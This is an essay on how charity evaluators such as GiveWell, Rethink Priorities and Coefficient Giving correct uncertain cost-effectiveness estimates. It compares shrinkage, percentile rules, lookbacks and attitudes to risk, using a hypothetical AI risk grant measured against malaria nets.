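GiveWell prefers to correct inputs because it's easier to judge whether deworming could plausibly raise incomes by 10% than whether a whole programme could be 20 times as good as giving people cash. Correcting only the final figure could also leave a mistaken input unnoticed. When a final figure looks surprising, GiveWell's researchers look for the inputs responsible and reconsider them.

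Evaluators don't always notice when an estimate is weak. GiveWell had reduced the estimated effect of malaria nets by 59% in Chad and 14% in neighbouring Nigeria to account for insecticide resistance in mosquitoes. This adjustment alone made nets look twice as effective in Nigeria. But the tests behind the figures were so noisy that in many countries the share of mosquitoes killed ranged from 0% to 100%. GiveWell had also assumed that rotavirus caused 2% of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar, compared with 36% in one Nigerian state. This implied that the rotavirus vaccine would prevent almost no such deaths in Bihar, although a trial in India had found that it reduced severe stomach illness by 54%.

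This method is much harder to apply to the $10 million AI risk grant. The donor could keep 13% of the estimated share of risk removed, as with the deworming result, which would lower the estimate from 200 times the malaria benchmark to 26 times. Making the same cut again for the factors the formula leaves out would lower it to 3.4 times. But GiveWell's researchers based their 1% prior for deworming on evidence about how treatment might affect income, such as through better health, and the donor has little comparable evidence for either cut.

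Under a policy that cites Karnofsky's 2014 post on cluster thinking, GiveWell also looks beyond its models and considers whether trusted experts support a programme, whether the programme's managers are competent, and whether someone can make a convincing case for it in words. While preparing the policy, GiveWell spoke to people who make similar decisions in finance and philanthropy, and none would rely entirely on a quantitative model. GiveWell conceded that it had no settled way to weigh these other considerations consistently.

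### Ranking by a pessimistic figure

In *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem* (2022), which shared first prize in GiveWell's contest, Noah Haber argued that GiveWell was biased toward uncertain programmes because it funded those whose best-guess value was above a threshold, however wide the range around it. This bias is another case of the optimizer's curse. Haber wanted GiveWell to put a range on each input, simulate the results, and decide by a low percentile, such as the 20th, which is the value a programme has an 80% chance of exceeding.

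GiveWell replied that this would correct for the same uncertainty twice, since it had already lowered the doubtful inputs. For example, after cutting deworming's effect by 87%, it would then rank the programme by a pessimistic reading of the reduced estimate. If it adjusted final figures at all, GiveWell would prefer to start again from the raw data and shrink each result toward a prior for that programme.

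The running example shows how much the order of these steps matters. The 20th percentile is 0.84 standard deviations below the median, so for the raw estimate it is

200 ÷ 10^(0.84 × 1.5) = 11

| Rule | Value of the AI risk grant, as a multiple of the malaria benchmark |
|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 200 |
| 20th percentile of the raw estimate | 11 |
| Mean after shrinkage | 3.1 |
| 20th percentile after shrinkage | 0.68 |

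Used alone, Haber's rule would select the AI risk grant. As long as the error stays at 1.5 orders of magnitude, the rule divides every estimate by 18, so Salamon's figure of 40,000 would still be about 2,200. Karnofsky had objected to such fixed discounts because a large enough claim overcomes them. If the rule is applied after shrinkage, it rejects the grant even though the grant's expected value is three times that of nets, which is the over-correction GiveWell feared.

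The donor also has to apply the rule to both options, but the last row treats the malaria figure as exact. In GiveWell's example, a net campaign in Uganda, the best guess was 18 times the value of cash transfers, with a middle range of 7 to 27 times. If the range is roughly log-normal, the 20th percentile is about a third of the best guess. The AI risk grant, at 0.68, would then rank above nets again.

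A percentile can describe uncertainty about a grant's expected value, as the figures above do, or uncertainty about what the grant will actually achieve. If the donor ranked grants by the 20th percentile of actual results, this grant would score zero, because it has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing extinction. So would any other grant with less than an 80% chance of success.

A reader objected that Haber's demonstration relied on normal distributions, which made programmes look more alike than they probably are. If a few are far better than the rest, ordinary errors are less likely to hide them. Haber replied that he had used them for convenience, and that his decision rules were very sensitive to the lower end of a range but not to how far the upper end extended.

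That is a drawback for anyone seeking rare successes. With the wider prior considered earlier (standard deviation 1.0), the AI risk grant has an adjusted mean of 32 times the benchmark but a 20th percentile of only 1.0, so a donor who follows Haber's rule would see no advantage in it over nets.

These choices can affect ordinary health charities too. Another entry, *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, applies an explicit Bayesian adjustment to GiveWell's top charities. Shrinking the estimates moved New Incentives, which pays caregivers in northern Nigeria to have children vaccinated, from second to fourth. When the author modelled only a quarter of the uncertainty, it fell only to third. Leaving out some sources of error can therefore change a ranking even if the evaluator leaves out the same proportion for every charity. The author no longer endorses all of the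 post's arguments.

GiveWell agreed to publish ranges as a reminder of how uncertain its figures were. An anonymous reader later asked what had happened to that plan in *Does GiveWell still plan to model the uncertainty of their...*. Cohen answered that GiveWell hadn't yet added ranges for its final figures and should, but still didn't intend to base decisions on the ranges.

### Checking old estimates against results

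GiveWell has since begun comparing its predictions with what happened, in reviews it calls lookbacks. It published one on New Incentives in July 2025, and its staff discussed that one and three others in a June 2026 webinar, *Looking Back to Give Better*.

GiveWell had predicted that its first $17 million for New Incentives would prevent about 4,000 deaths, and now thinks it prevented about 8,000. The main reason is that the programme cost about half as much per child as expected. New Incentives became more efficient as it grew, and the Nigerian currency lost value, so each dollar paid for more. This is some evidence against the formal adjustment that would have ranked the charity lower, but one good result, due partly to exchange rates, doesn't show that the adjustment was wrong.

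One programme put chlorine dispensers near water sources. GiveWell expected about half of the people there to use them, but only about a sixth did. The charity's own monitoring missed this, apparently because staff didn't follow the written procedure for choosing households and reading chlorine tests. Three or four modest biases multiplied together to produce a large error. GiveWell found the problem only because another study it had funded in Kenya covered some of the same areas.

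The other two grants, for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and for pneumonia treatment in Tanzania, turned out about as cost-effective as predicted. If we count the four errors as factors of 2, 1/3, 1 and 1, the typical error is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of two. Four grants picked for a webinar are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. A lookback also usually can't remeasure everything. For example, GiveWell has no new trial of whether New Incentives reduces deaths. Still, these lookbacks start the kind of record of past errors that Chris Smith said charities rarely have.

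GiveWell's estimates can also be too low. Its *May 2026 Updates* (2026) reported that a 2021 grant to Fortify Health, which adds nutrients to flour, had done far better than estimated, and GiveWell renewed its support with $10 million. GiveWell had long compared programmes with GiveDirectly's cash transfers, and new research led it to conclude that those transfers were three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. It now uses a different benchmark, based on the value of extra spending by someone living in poverty.

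In a statement updated in September, GiveWell (2026) still calls its estimates "extremely rough" and advises readers not to take them literally. As of May, it was funding programmes that it estimated to be at least 6 times as good as its benchmark. When two programmes have similar estimates, it relies heavily on other factors, such as the organisation's record. Cohen said in the webinar that the New Incentives estimate was wrong by more than the difference between 8 and 10 times the benchmark, though it's tempting to reject a programme at 8 times when the threshold is 10.

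The Tanzanian grant is the closest of these to an AI risk grant, because the charity was trying to influence other people's decisions. It helped the government improve supplies of amoxicillin, an antibiotic for pneumonia, and the share of health facilities that stocked it rose from about 50% to 90%. The government might have managed this anyway, so GiveWell also tracked medicines that the charity hadn't worked on. Supplies of those rose too, but more slowly. Officials also told a GiveWell researcher how the charity had helped them forecast demand. A donor could evaluate an AI policy grant the same way, by asking officials what they changed and comparing that with rules the charity didn't work on. That might reduce the error in the estimated share of risk removed, though the donor would still have to guess how much a rule reduces the chance of catastrophe.

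### Simulations and attitudes to risk

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a model in 2023 to compare work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Each input is a range, and the model runs many times, drawing one value from each range in every run. An existential risk project may reduce the risk, increase it or have no effect. In most runs it has no effect, so its average value depends on the few runs in which the effect is huge.

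The ranges are still largely judgements. A reader noticed that the model's figure for cash transfers, one of the simplest programmes to assess, was about two-thirds higher than GiveWell's estimates implied. The modellers described their range for cash transfers as mostly arbitrary.

Rethink Priorities has also studied how rankings change when donors dislike risk. It distinguishes donors who especially want to avoid terrible outcomes for the world from donors who especially want to avoid spending money that makes no difference. These two preferences have opposite effects on an AI risk grant's ranking.

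A simple way to represent dislike of risk is to replace a probability p with p², which reduces small probabilities most. Suppose the donor applies this to the chance that the grant makes a difference. The raw estimate gives the grant a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving 8 billion people, so its value becomes

(1 ÷ 20,000)² × 8,000,000,000 = 20 lives

Now suppose the donor applies the same rule to the chance that humanity survives, which the grant raises from 95% to 95.005%. The value is

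(0.95005² − 0.95²) × 8,000,000,000 ≈ 760,000 lives

| Attitude to risk | Value of the AI risk grant, in lives |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary expected value) | 400,000 |
| Avoiding the worst outcomes for the world (p²) | 760,000 |
| Mild dislike of making no difference (p^1.5) | 2,800 |
| Stronger dislike of making no difference (p²) | 20 |

Malaria nets save about 2,000 people for the same money and are very likely to make a difference, so these attitudes barely change the nets' value. A donor who strongly dislikes the risk of making no difference would choose nets, while the others would choose the AI risk grant.

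It's hard to see why a donor who cares only about other people should want to be sure they personally made a difference. If 20,000 donors each made an independent grant like this one, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%, but under the strictest rule every donor would decline to make the grant. Avoiding small chances is easier to defend when the donor doesn't trust the 1-in-20,000 estimate, but shrinkage already corrects for that.

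### How funders compare speculative grants

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supports both GiveWell's recommendations and riskier projects, so it has to compare them. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) describes how researchers at both organisations estimated the value of some of the same grants. For GiveWell's grants, Coefficient Giving's estimates were only 11% higher on average. But for Coefficient Giving's own grants, many of which were bets on policy or research, its estimates were about three times GiveWell's. In a 2022 comparison, the difference had been only 27%.

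Coefficient Giving gave both sets of researchers equal weight and settled on a "fudge factor" of 1.6 for converting between the two organisations' units, up from 1.18. It also concluded that more of GiveWell's benefits came from better health, which it values more highly than GiveWell does. The two changes made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better, and Coefficient Giving committed $175 million for 2026 partly because of them. In July 2026 it raised this to $1 billion, an increase that Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls a one-off surge.

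The comparison is a useful check because the second team had no stake in the grants. It doesn't show which team was right, and GiveWell's researchers may be too sceptical of policy work. Coefficient Giving said its expected values still shouldn't be taken literally and had a substantial margin of error. It also decided to be slightly more generous to GiveWell than its calculations implied, in case it was biased toward its own projects.

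Evaluators also used judgement in other ways. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, saw some extra value in supporting GiveWell's safer grants alongside riskier ones, as a modest form of worldview diversification. His colleague Otis Reid thought the estimates already captured the benefits.

Dividing the AI risk grant's raw estimate by a fudge factor of three, to match the disagreement over speculative grants, would still leave it at 67 times the benchmark. The factor also comes from projects in global health and wellbeing, while AI risk belongs to a different part of Coefficient Giving's portfolio, so a donor can't use the result to compare an AI grant with nets. Coefficient Giving relied on a committee's judgement for its later grants to MIRI.

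Donors to global health can also use assessments of the evaluators themselves. Giving What We Can, which Karnofsky had once criticised for taking published figures too literally, decided in *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* to keep relying on GiveWell, and on no other evaluator in that field. It sends all the money in its global health fund to GiveWell's All Grants Fund. GiveWell now recommends that fund to donors generally, whereas it used to suggest a different one to those who wanted the most certainty. Readers of the forum discussion described earlier were still asking whether AI risk had an equivalent of GiveWell.

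Cluster thinking also affects how people choose between strategies. Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, found that many people he met at an effective altruism conference dismissed a policy or technical success because they thought it would matter only if something much harder also happened. He agreed that the harder thing might well not happen, but thought the success could still prove very useful in some other way.

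Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law requiring AI companies to report accidents would be fully effective only if countries also signed a treaty, which has a 10% chance. Someone who counts only that route values the law at 10% of its full effect. If the law would achieve a fifth as much without a treaty, its value is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%

or nearly three times as much. A commenter replied that a sequence thinker could simply include the second route in the model, and doubted that sequence thinkers were especially prone to leaving such things out. The commenter is right about the arithmetic. Levin's advice is still useful to someone who suspects that a law will help in ways nobody has listed yet, though the same reasoning could excuse almost any policy unless the person also looks for ways it could do harm.

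### Is the evidence for existential risk too thin?

The philosopher David Thorstad spent three years at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where half his job was to study longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. In the podcast interview *David Thorstad*, Pierson and Gibert asked him why he had become a critic of longtermism. He admired effective altruists' work on poverty and disease because it rested on good evidence. He thought the turn to existential risk had replaced it with work that had less impact and was less well supported.

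Thorstad doubts that the risk is very high or that the projects meant to reduce it achieve much. He is especially sceptical of the time of perils hypothesis, and a simple model shows why so much depends on it. Suppose every century has the same 5% risk of extinction and each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount. Surviving this century is then worth 20 centuries on average, counting this one. If a grant removes a thousandth of this century's risk, it adds

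0.05 × 0.001 × 20 = 0.001 centuries

The answer is the same for any constant risk, because when the risk is higher, the grant removes more of it but protects a shorter future. With 8 billion people living for 70 years each, a thousandth of a century is worth about 11 million lives. That is 29 times the example's original 400,000, but far from astronomical. If the risk falls to almost nothing after this century and humanity lasts for a million centuries, the grant is worth 50,000 times as much as under a constant risk.

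Chappell's reply, that the hypothesis needs only a modest probability, is partly persuasive. Even a 1% chance of the million-century future would make the grant worth about 500 times as much as it is under constant risk. But the 1% estimate still needs evidence, and any error in the estimated share of the risk that the grant removes affects both versions of the calculation.

The running example counts only people now alive, so Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils don't affect it directly, but his doubts about the size of the risk and the value of the projects do. The AI incidents of 2026 are relevant to the size of the risk but hardly to the value of the projects.

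He also thinks some of this work has done harm, because campaigns about extinction provoked a backlash against AI regulation in general. He pointed to a failed bill in California and said that more immediate problems, such as fraud and deepfake pornography, had gone without the regulation they needed. One of his interviewers replied that other AI risks seemed to receive plenty of attention, citing the number of academic jobs in AI ethics that had nothing to do with extinction. Neither measured the campaigns' effect, and the California bill had opponents with commercial reasons to defeat it.

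Thorstad doesn't reject everything that longtermists support. He thinks they were right to warn about pandemics before COVID-19 and that preventing the next one is worthwhile. But he distinguishes good projects from the best ones, and suspects that preventing malaria may come out ahead once donors stop counting enormous future populations. In the running example, that depends on the correction they use:

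| Organisation or author | Rule | What it protects against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | Correct weak inputs, rank by best guess, then weigh other evidence | Taking lucky or implausible results at face value | Errors in inputs that nobody can check, and in how the model fits together |
| Haber | Rank by a low percentile | Favouring programmes because their estimates are noisy | Small chances of very large benefits |
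| Rethink Priorities | Simulate whole ranges and compare attitudes to risk | Hiding possible harm, or a ranking that depends on one attitude | Whether the ranges are right, and which attitude to adopt |
| Coefficient Giving, in global health | Compare estimates with GiveWell's and apply a fudge factor | Optimism about its own grants | Differences between individual grants, and how AI risk compares with health |
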